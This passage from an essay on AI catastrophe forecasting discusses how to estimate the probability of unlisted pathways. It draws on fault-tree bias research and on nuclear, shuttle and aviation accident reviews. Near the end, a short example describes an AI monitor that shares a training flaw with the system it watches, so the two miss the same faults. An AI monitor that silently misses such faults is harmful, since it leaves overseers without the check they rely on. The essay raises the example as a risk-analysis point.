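That partial cure is one more reason for the AI forecaster to search for new pathways before she puts a number on the residual. But people already knew about the branches in these experiments and would have recognised them at once, as a mechanic would if reminded of the ignition system. Nobody can remind a forecaster of a pathway that no one has conceived, so the experiments bear most directly on the part of her residual that she could have listed.

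### Three possible reasons

Psychologists have offered several explanations, each suggesting a different remedy. Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three of them in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was and separately observed people generating causes of the fault.

One explanation is availability. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and listed causes come to mind more easily than unlisted ones. If this is the reason, thinking of more causes should help people put a more accurate share on "everything else".

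Another reason is ambiguity about where problems belong. When a branch is removed, people may put its contents under a neighbouring branch instead of under "all other problems". For example, someone who sees no ignition branch might count a worn spark plug as an engine problem. In an AI forecast, precise wording and a rule for mixed cases are the best protection against this.

The third explanation is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, so little is left over. This is often sensible, because a list that a competent engineer spent a month on probably omits less than one somebody wrote in an hour. The students went wrong because the experimenters had deliberately removed large branches. For an AI survey, the remedy is to tell respondents how the surveyors chose the pathways and why they left others out.

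### Support theory

Two broader theories try to explain how the description of a set of outcomes affects its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, start from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

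P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's main claim is about what happens when you "unpack" a description into its parts. Suppose A covers the same cases as "A₁ or A₂". Then, as Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing an outcome's parts increases its support, and judging each part separately increases it further. "Joe will fly to Miami this year" gets less support than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure", even though the longer version is meant to cover the same trips. Listing the parts may remind people of something they had overlooked, or make the parts seem more important.

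"Everything else" is about as packed as a description can be. Suppose the forecaster's five listed pathways have a combined support of 6 and "everything else" has a support of 2. She would say that an AI catastrophe has a 25% chance of coming by an unlisted route. She then unpacks the residual into a war over AI chips, a laboratory leak, a harvest failure caused by bad AI advice, and whatever remains. If each of the four has a support of 1, the residual's support doubles to 4 and its share rises to 4/10, or 40%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

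40% is not necessarily the better answer. When people judge each possibility separately against all the others combined, their probabilities typically add up to more than 100%. Brenner and Koehler use the Oscar for Best Picture as an example. Somebody who considers one of five nominated films thinks about that film in detail and lumps the other four together, so they give that film too high a probability. If the forecaster unpacked her residual into fifty vivid stories and estimated each separately, her total could be too high for the same reason.

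How much people underweight the lumped alternatives also seems to vary. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky proposed in 1997 that people do this more when the evidence for the possibility they are considering is stronger. In one of their experiments, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. Extra information that made every suspect look more guilty also made the five probabilities add up to a larger total. Someone who has just spent a week on a persuasive account of machine takeover may therefore give especially little thought to other outcomes.

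The theory has known failures. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report some experiments in which the two probabilities added up to more than 100% and others in which they added up to less. A forecaster is therefore worth asking for both the chance that a catastrophe comes by a listed route and the chance that it doesn't, to check whether her answers add up to 100%.

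### Starting from an equal split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a simpler account. They suggest that people start by giving each box on a form the same probability, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Their answers are therefore biased towards an equal split over whatever boxes the form has, an effect called partition dependence.

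The first two of five studies showed the effect for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. The next two showed that it weakens as people know more about the subject. The last showed that leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes designing such questions, are also susceptible. The weaker effect among knowledgeable people is only limited reassurance for AI forecasters, because "everything else" is the part of the forecast that everybody knows least about.

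Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had already shown in 2003 that wording alone can suggest how many possibilities to consider. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, yes and no, and an equal split gives each 50%. "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, and an equal split gives each 14%. The questions mean the same thing, but students who were given the first type of wording gave higher probabilities. The samples were small, with 42 to 144 people in each of the studies that other researchers later repeated.

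Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans. They did so as a registered report, a format in which a journal or reviewing body accepts the plan in advance. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, who handled the review, records that they collected no data until after that acceptance. Their results for the probability questions were:

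| Question | Equal split under each wording | Mean answer under each wording | Implied weight on the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Sports, one outcome of seven | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| Share prices, one company of thirty | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Weather, five days of seven | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
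| Job offer, one candidate of ten | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction, although the one for share prices is too small to distinguish from chance and the one for sports is borderline. For the five-day question, the yes-or-no wording, with two possibilities, suggests a lower figure than the wording with seven. People gave lower answers too, so the yes-or-no wording doesn't just raise every answer.

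Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. Of their eleven comparisons with the original effect sizes, one matched, seven were smaller and three showed no effect. One of those three involved a choice instead of a probability. Participants could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's share price rose the most that day in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23% of those who saw the yes-or-no wording took the gamble, against 11% of the others. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%. (The original researchers paid out on some of the choices and the replication did not, which may matter.)

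The last column of the table assumes that each answer is a weighted average of the equal split and the person's real belief. People were randomly assigned a wording, so the two groups should hold the same beliefs on average. The weight on the equal split is therefore the gap between the groups' answers divided by the gap between their equal splits. For the job offer, that is 12.4 points divided by 40, or 0.31. These weights may be too low for a printed form, since some people will have ignored the hint in the wording, and six boxes on a page are harder to ignore.

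### Neither account is enough alone

Fox and Clemen argue that the older explanations of pruning bias (availability, ambiguity and a wish to go along with what the experimenter seems to expect) can't fully account for partition dependence. Partition dependence can't fully account for pruning bias either, as the car experiment shows. A shortened tree had four boxes, so an equal split would put 25% on "all other problems". Someone who started there and adjusted part of the way towards the proper 44% to 61% would have ended above 25%, but all three groups with a shortened tree ended below it.

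Those people must have believed that "all other problems" was a small category, presumably because the missing branches had not come to mind. This explanation is much closer to support theory. Both processes seem to operate: people underestimate what an unspecific description contains, then drift towards an equal split. Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) uses a model that combines the support for an event with a term for the equal split to try to reduce the bias.

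### Few boxes inflate the residual, many starve it

Pruning bias makes the residual too small. The pull toward an equal split can make it too small or too large, depending on the number of boxes. Suppose one person believes the residual share is 30% and another believes it is 10%, and both put a weight of 0.4 on the equal split.

| Boxes on the form, including "everything else" | Equal split | Answer if the belief is 30% | Answer if the belief is 10% |
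|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 26% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 25% | 13% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% | 8% |

Both people overstate the probability of "everything else" when a form offers only "listed" and "unlisted", but understate it when the form has 25 options, as MIT's list of 24 risks would if somebody added "everything else". The share they give it therefore depends on how finely the surveyor divides the named pathways. Splitting "AI takeover" into four versions, for example, will tend to shrink the share for "everything else" even though it still covers the same outcomes.

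The invented forecast also has a row for "no catastrophe". With the five pathways and the residual, that makes seven rows, six of which are catastrophes. If the forecaster believes the total risk is 8%, a weight of only 0.05 on the equal split would raise her total to about 12%. A form with just "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would raise it to about 10%. When probabilities are small, a long list of disasters can therefore exaggerate the total while it shrinks the residual's share.

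Giving a range does not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on the partition. With the same weight of 0.4, a forecaster who believes the share is between 10% and 50% would write 13% to 37% on a form with six boxes, which is too narrow and too low at the top.

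### The 2020 survey as an example

In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, the mean for "other scenarios" was 25%, and an equal split over the six boxes would have been 16.7%. If w is the weight on the equal split, the belief behind a stated share is:

belief = (stated share − w/6) / (1 − w)

With w at 0.4, this gives (25% − 6.7%) / 0.6, or about 31%. The 0.4 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the weight for these respondents, and the replication's implied weights range from almost zero to 0.47. It is better to try several weights and convert each resulting share into a residual probability, using the listed total of 6% from the invented forecast.

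| Assumed weight | Belief behind a stated 25% | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 3.6% |

The weight here could be low, because the respondents worked in the field and knowledge weakens the effect. But it could also be high, because they had little confidence in their own answers, which suggests that they had little reason to depart from an equal split.

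The correction raises the average only because the average was already above 16.7%. At a weight of 0.4, someone who answered 10% would actually believe the share was under 6%. Correcting everyone's answers therefore spreads them further apart. At the same weight, a 15-point spread in answers corresponds to a 25-point spread in beliefs, so the experts may have disagreed about unlisted pathways more than their answers showed.

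This calculation also leaves out pruning bias. If respondents gave too little thought to what "other scenarios" might contain, they would assign it an even higher share after thinking harder. The car experiment can't be used to estimate how much higher, because its experimenters knew exactly which branches they had removed.

### Better ways to ask

A forecaster can remove some of these effects from her own answer, or from a survey, by changing how she asks the question. None of the experiments above tested these steps on AI forecasts, but each step is based on their findings.

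She should ask for the residual before anyone estimates the listed pathways. Respondents need to see the list to know what counts as unlisted, but support theory predicts that they will give the remaining possibilities less thought after an hour of building cases for the listed pathways. She could also have them write down a few unlisted pathways before they answer, as Dubé-Rioux and Russo's managers did with causes.

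The question should compare only listed routes with unlisted ones, as in "If AI causes such a catastrophe, what is the chance that it comes by a route outside these five?" Because there are only two categories, splitting one of the named routes can't change the result. This wording also keeps the share separate from the total risk, which a different question can cover. The drawback is that having two categories pulls answers towards 50%, which will usually make them too high.

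She can measure that pull by asking again with a different set of boxes. Suppose one group puts 36% on "unlisted" when the only other box is "listed", and a similar group puts 25% on it when the form has all six boxes. The answers differ by 11 points, while the equal splits (50% and 16.7%) differ by 33.3, so the weight is 11/33.3, or 0.33. The formula then gives a belief of about 29%, and a residual probability of about 2.5% if the listed pathways add up to 6%.

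The comparison works best with different, randomly chosen people for each version, because anyone who answers both will remember the earlier figure and try to be consistent. A forecaster working alone could leave a few weeks between the versions. If the two-box answer is lower than the six-box answer, the model doesn't fit, and she shouldn't use it to correct anything.

Even without the model, the two answers give a range for the real belief. As long as that belief is between 16.7% and 50%, a bias toward an equal split raises the two-box answer and lowers the six-box answer, so the belief should lie between 25% and 36%. If the listed outcomes total 6%, the residual probability should be between 2% and about 3.4%.

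## What engineering risk analyses left out, according to accident reviews

Careful questioning can improve the forecaster's judgement about her residual, but it can't show whether that judgement is any good. Accidents provide an outside check, because investigators can see whether a risk analysis finished beforehand included the accident. Nuclear power has the best record for this, because engineers published a full analysis of reactor accidents in 1975 and it can be checked against several serious accidents since.

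### The 1975 study and its forerunners

For twenty years, engineers doubted that anyone could produce such an analysis. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, describes an attempt at Hanford, where General Electric ran the reactors that made plutonium for American nuclear weapons. In a 1953 memo, Hanford's head of statistics proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and combining their probabilities. Eight months later, the company accepted that it couldn't get realistic figures this way, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail.

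In the 1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The commission didn't believe the estimates, and its staff traced much of the error to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once.

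Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. But if a maintenance crew disables both pumps by making the same mistake on them one time in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often. The diagram shows both pumps but omits this shared cause of failure.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. More than 50 people worked on it for about three years. Robert Budnitz, a physicist who later helped review it, said the aim was "to identify every single accident sequence that matters". The team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100 reactors.

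The main danger in such a plant is a core melt, in which cooling fails and the fuel overheats and melts. The team estimated its frequency at once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They gave a margin of error of a factor of five, so the true rate could be anywhere from once in 4,000 to once in 100,000 reactor-years.

The study also changed which accidents engineers worried about. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but the study ranked small leaks of cooling water, human error, and the loss of all mains and backup electricity as more important.

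### The Browns Ferry fire

The team released a draft in August 1974. On 22 March 1975, before the team had finished the final version, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled safety systems that engineers had counted as independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for separating the systems' cables.

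After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that relieved the reactor's pressure. Without those valves they couldn't keep the pressure low, and the only pump still supplying water was a small one meant for another job. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final study, acknowledges that the draft considered large electrical fires but did not quantify their risk. The study team then added an estimate and concluded that it made no significant difference. Their overall estimate of the probability of a core melt fell slightly, from 6 to 5 in 100,000, because they had corrected small errors elsewhere.

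In their 1978 review for the NRC, Lewis and colleagues said that the study had not predicted the fire. They also objected to the team's later analysis of the fire. The team had put the chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt at 1 in 300, a figure that depended on when the last four relief valves might have failed. The team took the observed time of five and a half hours as an average and assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment, which implied a 63% chance that they would fail within that time.

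In fact the valves ran on compressed air, and the operators had used up the air by opening and closing them. The same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank. An AI forecaster who names a pathway after a near miss can make the same mistake. Naming the pathway removes it from her probability for unlisted outcomes, but the probability she gives it may have little to do with how it works.

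The fire also exposed an omission that made the estimated risk too high. Lewis and colleagues credited the operators, who improvised well, with saving the reactor. Outside the analysis of the fire, the study made almost no allowance for people coping with an accident in ways no procedure describes. The corresponding omission in an AI forecast is the ways of surviving that Cappelen and colleagues left out of their four stories.

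### What the review group said about completeness

No list of accident sequences can be complete in the mathematical sense, so Lewis and colleagues counted a missing sequence as significant only if it would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since the study came out, although engineers had recalculated several of the known sequences. The reviewers were still "of mixed minds", and some had a nagging feeling that something would turn up.

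The members who felt reassured argued from experience. American power reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. That record was too short to confirm the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but the upper limit it set on the rate was less than a hundred times the estimate. If accident sequences the study had missed made the true rate much higher, early signs of them should have started to appear, and none had, except perhaps at Browns Ferry. They concluded that unidentified sequences might add a little to the risk or multiply it by a small factor, but would not multiply it by ten.

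If missing sequences double the total risk, the residual share is 50%. The share is 67% if they triple the total and 90% if they multiply it by ten. A group of experts could therefore call a risk analysis fairly complete while allowing that it left out half the risk or more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more skeptical. He questioned whether anyone could show that the total risk from all known and unknown sequences in such a complex machine was much lower than the limit already set by experience.

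The reviewers agreed that a factor of five was too small a margin of error, though they couldn't say by how much. The team had too little data on many components, used some poor statistics and applied results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the differences. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

Some of the errors did make the risk look too high. In *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, a report for the electricity industry's research institute, Erdmann and Kelly (1979) reanalysed the system that stops the chain reaction in one of the two reactor types and found the study's analysis too pessimistic by a factor of about ten. Such errors matter when anyone judges a list's completeness from the total risk, because overestimating one risk can offset the omission of another. In the invented AI forecast, a total of 8% could be right even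 if the listed pathways should have been given 3% and the residual 5%.

### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. On 28 March, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps in one of Unit 2's cooling circuits stopped. The backup supply also failed, because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then it stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread a gauge, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

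People disagree about whether the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island proves that the Reactor Safety Study was right or that it missed what mattered. Defenders can point to the study's emphasis on small leaks, since a valve that sticks open is a small leak. The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, took this view. It noted that the study had rated small leaks as much more likely than large ones. American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the commission concluded that, on the study's figures, an accident like this should have been expected within that time.

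That conclusion can only apply to the leak, the first half of the accident, which the study treated as likely. At 5 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number in 400 reactor-years is 0.02, so the study implied only a 2% chance of any core melt by that date, or about 10% at the top of its margin of error.

The operators' decision to turn down a working cooling system linked the two halves. The study's fault trees included people who forgot to act or left a valve in the wrong position, but made little allowance for trained people who deliberately take the wrong action because they misunderstand what is happening. Three Mile Island's reactor also came from a different manufacturer than the study's example of that type, and the relief valve in its design opened far more often.

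The study therefore included the accident's general class but not its exact sequence, and it gave too low a probability that the class would end in a melted core. If the study's "small leak" is read as a row in a forecast, the accident belongs in that row, and the error is in the row's probability, not in the residual. Budnitz probably meant this when he said, some forty years after the study, that it had missed no important sequences.

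Listing the danger did little to prevent it. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still gave too little attention to small leaks and human error, three years after the study had identified both.

### Fukushima and the hazards outside the scope

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner had prepared it for waves of less than 6 metres. The water flooded the backup generators and switchgear, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

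Fukushima Daiichi's own risk studies left out the tsunami. They dealt mainly with faults that start inside a plant, such as broken pipes and failed pumps. Engineers had known for decades that a plant without electricity could melt down. The 1975 study had stressed this danger, and Bartel notes that the NRC made a rule about it in 1988.

The tsunami was also a known hazard. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, and managers asked for further study instead of building defences. The risk analysis still left it out, just as the AI forecaster left out a war over chips.

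A kind of cause left out of a risk analysis can add as much risk as everything in it. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues said the Reactor Safety Study had not convinced them that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. American plants later studied earthquakes properly, and in one group of these studies, about a fifth of the reactors had a core-damage frequency from earthquakes at least as high as from all internal faults. For those reactors, an analysis of internal faults alone would have missed at least half the combined risk.

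### Predicted and observed accident rates

Another way to test an analysis is to compare the number of accidents it predicts with the number that happen. By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, which should have produced 0.7 core melts at the 1975 study's rate. Three major accidents had melted fuel: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. If the study's rate were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more would be about 4%.

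This is weaker evidence than it looks. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design that the study never examined. Without Chernobyl, the chance of the remaining two accidents is about one in six. The study's upper limit of once in 4,000 reactor-years would have produced between three and four accidents, which fits the record well. (If each of the three reactors at Fukushima counts separately, the total rises to five, but one wave caused all three to melt.)

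An accident rate higher than predicted shows that an analysis was too optimistic, but not which part of it was wrong. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is about one in 4,800, compared with the study's estimate of one in 20,000. Attributing the whole difference to missing sequences would give a residual share of 76%, but the study did list small leaks, and much of the error at Three Mile Island was in the probability it gave them.

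Near misses are more common than accidents. The NRC calls a serious near miss a precursor and ranks it by the probability that it would lead to core damage, according to the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The first study of precursors started with 19,400 summaries of events reported between 1969 and 1979, according to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983). Analysts chose 529 for detailed review and found 169 potential precursors.

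From these they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 study's figure. The estimate has known faults. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) records that the analysts' early event trees were acknowledged to be inadequate. Reviewers for the NRC also warned against comparing the results with risk assessments, because plants often fix a fault after reporting it, so the old failure rate no longer applies.

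Precursors can also be sorted by whether risk analyses covered their kind, which is closer to what the AI forecaster needs. *Regulatory Effectiveness Observations from Recent ASP Analyses*, an NRC memo by Lanik, mentions eight precursors from 1993 to 2000 of kinds that plant risk assessments did not usually model. The total for those years can be estimated from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, which counts 262 precursors between 1969 and 2005, or about seven a year. At that average rate, there would have been about 57 precursors from 1993 to 2000, and Lanik's eight would be 14% of them.

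That figure is rough, because precursors may have been more or less common than average in the 1990s. Some of the eight also affected more than one reactor, and counting each reactor separately would raise the share. Still, the figure describes a method that had improved for two decades and was applied to machines that engineers knew well.

### A space shuttle and an airliner

Accident boards in other fields have made similar comparisons. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, making a hole in one of the carbon panels that protected the wing's front edge from heat. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing its crew of seven.

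NASA knew that debris could damage the space shuttle's heat shield. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had estimated the risk from losing heat-resistant tiles, including tiles knocked off by debris. The foam that doomed Columbia in 2003 hit a carbon panel rather than a tile, but the accident was very like one their analysis had covered. The investigating board found that foam had come off on many earlier flights, and that NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem as repeated good luck made people less worried about it.

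The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down on its own. It did so wrongly on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the accidents with Boeing's safety assessment and found that Boeing had considered this malfunction and tested pilots' responses to it in a simulator.

But those tests left out the faulty sensor that would activate the software. On the real flights, the same sensor also triggered several other warnings, which the pilots had to deal with all at once. Boeing's analysts had listed the malfunction but misjudged how pilots would respond to it, and analysts had made the same kind of mistake before Three Mile Island.

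### How regulators deal with omissions now

John Garrick, who co-wrote the 1981 definition of risk, has called incompleteness the leading criticism of quantitative risk assessment. Nuclear regulators have responded, as in NUREG-1855, by using one approach for known omissions and another for unknown ones.

A nuclear plant's analysts can leave a known hazard out of their risk assessment if it can't occur at the site, such as an avalanche on a plain. The American standard for these assessments also lets them leave it out if a pessimistic calculation puts the frequency of core damage from that hazard below one in a million per year.

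However, small omissions can add up. Fifteen hazards that each fall just below the limit could together add 15 in a million, compared with 50 in a million for everything in the 1975 study. The residual share from these known omissions alone would be 15/65, or 23%. Lewis and colleagues noticed the same issue in 1978. The study's team had assured them that the improbable sequences it dropped were small in total. They had no reason to doubt this, but they hadn't checked it.

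An AI forecaster can use this method for pathways she knows about but doesn't want to analyse. If she drops ten and is confident that none exceeds 0.05%, they add at most half a percentage point to her residual. She should record the limit and the number of pathways dropped so that readers can check the sum. The limit still rests on her judgement, because she can't do the kind of pessimistic calculation that engineers do for a flood.

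Wortman and Kee think nobody can quantify unknown omissions. Because of these omissions, an American nuclear plant's owner who wants to change its design or operation must show not only that the calculated increase in risk is small, but also that the plant keeps its safety margins and layers of defence. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for an extreme natural event that cuts off power and cooling for a long time, and their owners bought portable pumps and generators. A portable pump works equally well whether a tsunami, a tornado or an unforeseen event has disabled the fixed ones.

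### From accident reviews to a residual share

The simplest way to turn such reviews into a number is to divide:

residual share = accidents by unlisted routes / all accidents reviewed

It is hard to decide which accidents were unlisted, so the next table applies three readings of "unlisted" to the cases above. It compares Browns Ferry with the draft of the 1975 study, Three Mile Island with the final version, and the other accidents with the analyses available to the operators or manufacturers involved. The two 737 MAX crashes count as one case because they happened in the same way.

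| Accident | Was the general kind of failure listed? | Was the triggering event listed and assessed? | Was the full sequence listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | Yes: several cooling systems fail | No: fires had no number | No |
| Three Mile Island | Yes: small leak | Yes: relief valve sticks open | No: operators reduce working cooling |
| Fukushima | Yes: loss of all power | No: tsunami outside the scope | No |
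| *Columbia* | Yes: heat shield damaged | Yes: debris hits the heat shield | No: foam breaks a carbon panel |
| 737 MAX | Yes: controls push the nose down | Yes: software activates wrongly | No: many warnings at once |
| Unlisted share | 0 of 5, or 0% | 2 of 5, or 40% | 5 of 5, or 100% |

The same five accidents can therefore give an unlisted share anywhere from 0% to 100%. With the invented forecast's listed total of 6%, a share of 40% gives a residual probability of 4%, and a share of 0% gives zero. A share of 100% gives no finite answer, because it implies that the listed pathways have no chance of happening. Real events always differ in some detail from their descriptions, so a reviewer who demands an exact match will always find that the list failed.

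The right reading is the one that matches the forecaster's own list. Her first row, in which AI systems seize control and keep it by force, covers thousands of possible sequences. Such a takeover would still count as listed if the AI used an unexpected kind of weapon. Her second row is narrower because it specifies that people release the pathogen on purpose. Her rows therefore fall somewhere between the first two columns, and the third column is irrelevant to her forecast.

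The 40% is also seriously biased, because these five accidents are famous partly for surprising people, and accidents that closely followed a known pattern get less attention. The same problem affects more careful collections of cases. For example, *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* (Siu, Gifford and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten incidents chosen for what they could teach about storms and floods. Such a review is good for finding gaps in a method, but a share calculated from it would mostly reflect how the cases were chosen. Calculating an unbiased share would require every accident above some threshold of harm, or a random sample of them.

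Counting accidents equally can also mislead. Of the 262 precursors that the Union of Concerned Scientists counts, only three, including the Browns Ferry fire, had more than a 10% chance of leading to core damage. If each precursor is given the lowest probability in its band (10% for those three, 1% for the next two, and so on), the probabilities add up to about 0.36, and the top three account for 84% of that total. A list that omitted only those three would miss about 1% of the events but most of the danger. A reviewer with enough information should therefore weight each case by how close it came to disaster.

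Two people should sort the cases separately, using only the text of the original analysis and an account of what happened, because hindsight makes a vague sentence in an old report look like a prediction. If the reviewers disagree about a quarter of the cases, the range given for the share of accidents the analyses left out should reflect that disagreement.

### What carries over to AI

In all five accidents, people had already thought of the missing element or something close to it. Engineers knew about fires, tsunamis, confused operators and falling foam, and left them out or treated them too lightly. This suggests that an AI forecaster will gain more by checking what she has excluded from her scope than by trying to imagine something entirely new. (The pattern may be partly an effect of hindsight, since investigators who look hard enough can usually find an early warning.)

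Common-cause failure applies especially well to AI. Suppose a company uses one AI system to run a power grid and a second copy of the same system to watch for mistakes, and each misses a dangerous fault one time in 100. A flaw in their shared training could make both copies miss the same faults, so the chance that both miss a fault could be close to one in 100, rather than the one in 10,000 a forecaster might get by multiplying the two rates. The shared flaw would raise the probability of pathways already on the forecaster's list, and it could also create new ones that span several rows.

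The nuclear percentages don't transfer well to AI forecasts. An AI forecaster has much less to check her list against than reactor analysts had, so her list probably omits more than theirs did. But each outcome on her list is much broader than a typical accident sequence, so it covers more of what she failed to imagine. The nuclear record doesn't show which difference has the larger effect.

The forecaster can still use the record to check a number she has reached another way. The rough 14% from the precursors and the 40% from the five accidents correspond to residual probabilities of about 1% and 4%. If she had written 0.1%, she would need a reason to think her list of five AI pathways was far more complete than the reactor analyses were. A residual of 20% would mean that more than three-quarters of the risk lay outside her list, which is roughly what someone would conclude about the 1975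 study if they blamed omissions for every accident it failed to predict.

She could also start her own precursor review. She would take a list of AI risks published several years ago, collect every AI incident since then that caused more than a set amount of harm, and have two people decide which incidents fit an entry on the list. The resulting share wouldn't settle her last row, because small incidents may follow different routes from catastrophes. But it would come from AI systems instead of reactors, and she could repeat the count each year.

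## Scenario exercises that lacked the outcome that happened

The forecaster's five rows are less like a reactor analysis, which lists the ways one kind of machine can fail, than like the lists that governments, companies and AI researchers make when they try to imagine the next ten or twenty years. Many of those lists, including a few about AI, are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Working backwards from the event

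A fair comparison needs the same test for every exercise. A reviewer notes the exercise's date, what was on its list, and whether its authors gave probabilities. She then takes something that happened later and chooses one of three verdicts:

- Listed: an entry, as worded, covers the event at roughly the size it had.
- Listed but discounted: an entry covers the event, but the authors gave it a very low probability or set it aside.
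- Absent: no entry covers the event.

An event belonged in the residual, the probability reserved for unlisted outcomes, only if it was missing from the exercise's list. If the event was listed but discounted, the mistake was giving it too low a probability.

The reviewer has to start from the event, but most published scorecards start from the predictions and report a hit rate, which can't be converted into the unlisted share of what happened. Suppose a list names ten disasters. Two of them happen, and so does an eleventh that nobody listed. The hit rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, while the unlisted share of the disasters that happened is 1 out of 3. Without the eleventh disaster, the hit rate would still be 20%, but the unlisted share would be zero.

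Famous misses distort this record, as they do the record of accidents, and so do the successes that organisations advertise. The best protection is to score a whole series of forecasts, so that none is picked for being memorable. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this with its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, its editors count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Because the count starts from the predictions, it doesn't show how many important developments the editors never mentioned.

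### Britain's plans for a pandemic

The British government's risk assessments had a serious gap. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, they described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. In 2018 officials told a new health secretary that a pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year, based on the three that occurred in the twentieth century. They estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case".

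According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the assessments had only two entries for human infectious disease.

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the usual figure in the right-hand column.

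Whether the list included an outbreak like Covid-19 depends on the question it was meant to answer. It included one among the new diseases that might reach Britain, because officials had modelled the second entry on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. But influenza was the only entry for a disease that might kill 100,000 people in Britain. The AI forecaster also fixes the size of the harm first and then looks for routes to it, so by her standard the pandemic was missing from the list.

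In 2013 an expert committee judged that an outbreak on the scale of SARS was likely, but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. In response, the health department kept an entry for a SARS-sized outbreak and wrote none for a larger one. In effect, it treated a larger outbreak as having zero probability, although the experts had given no estimate.

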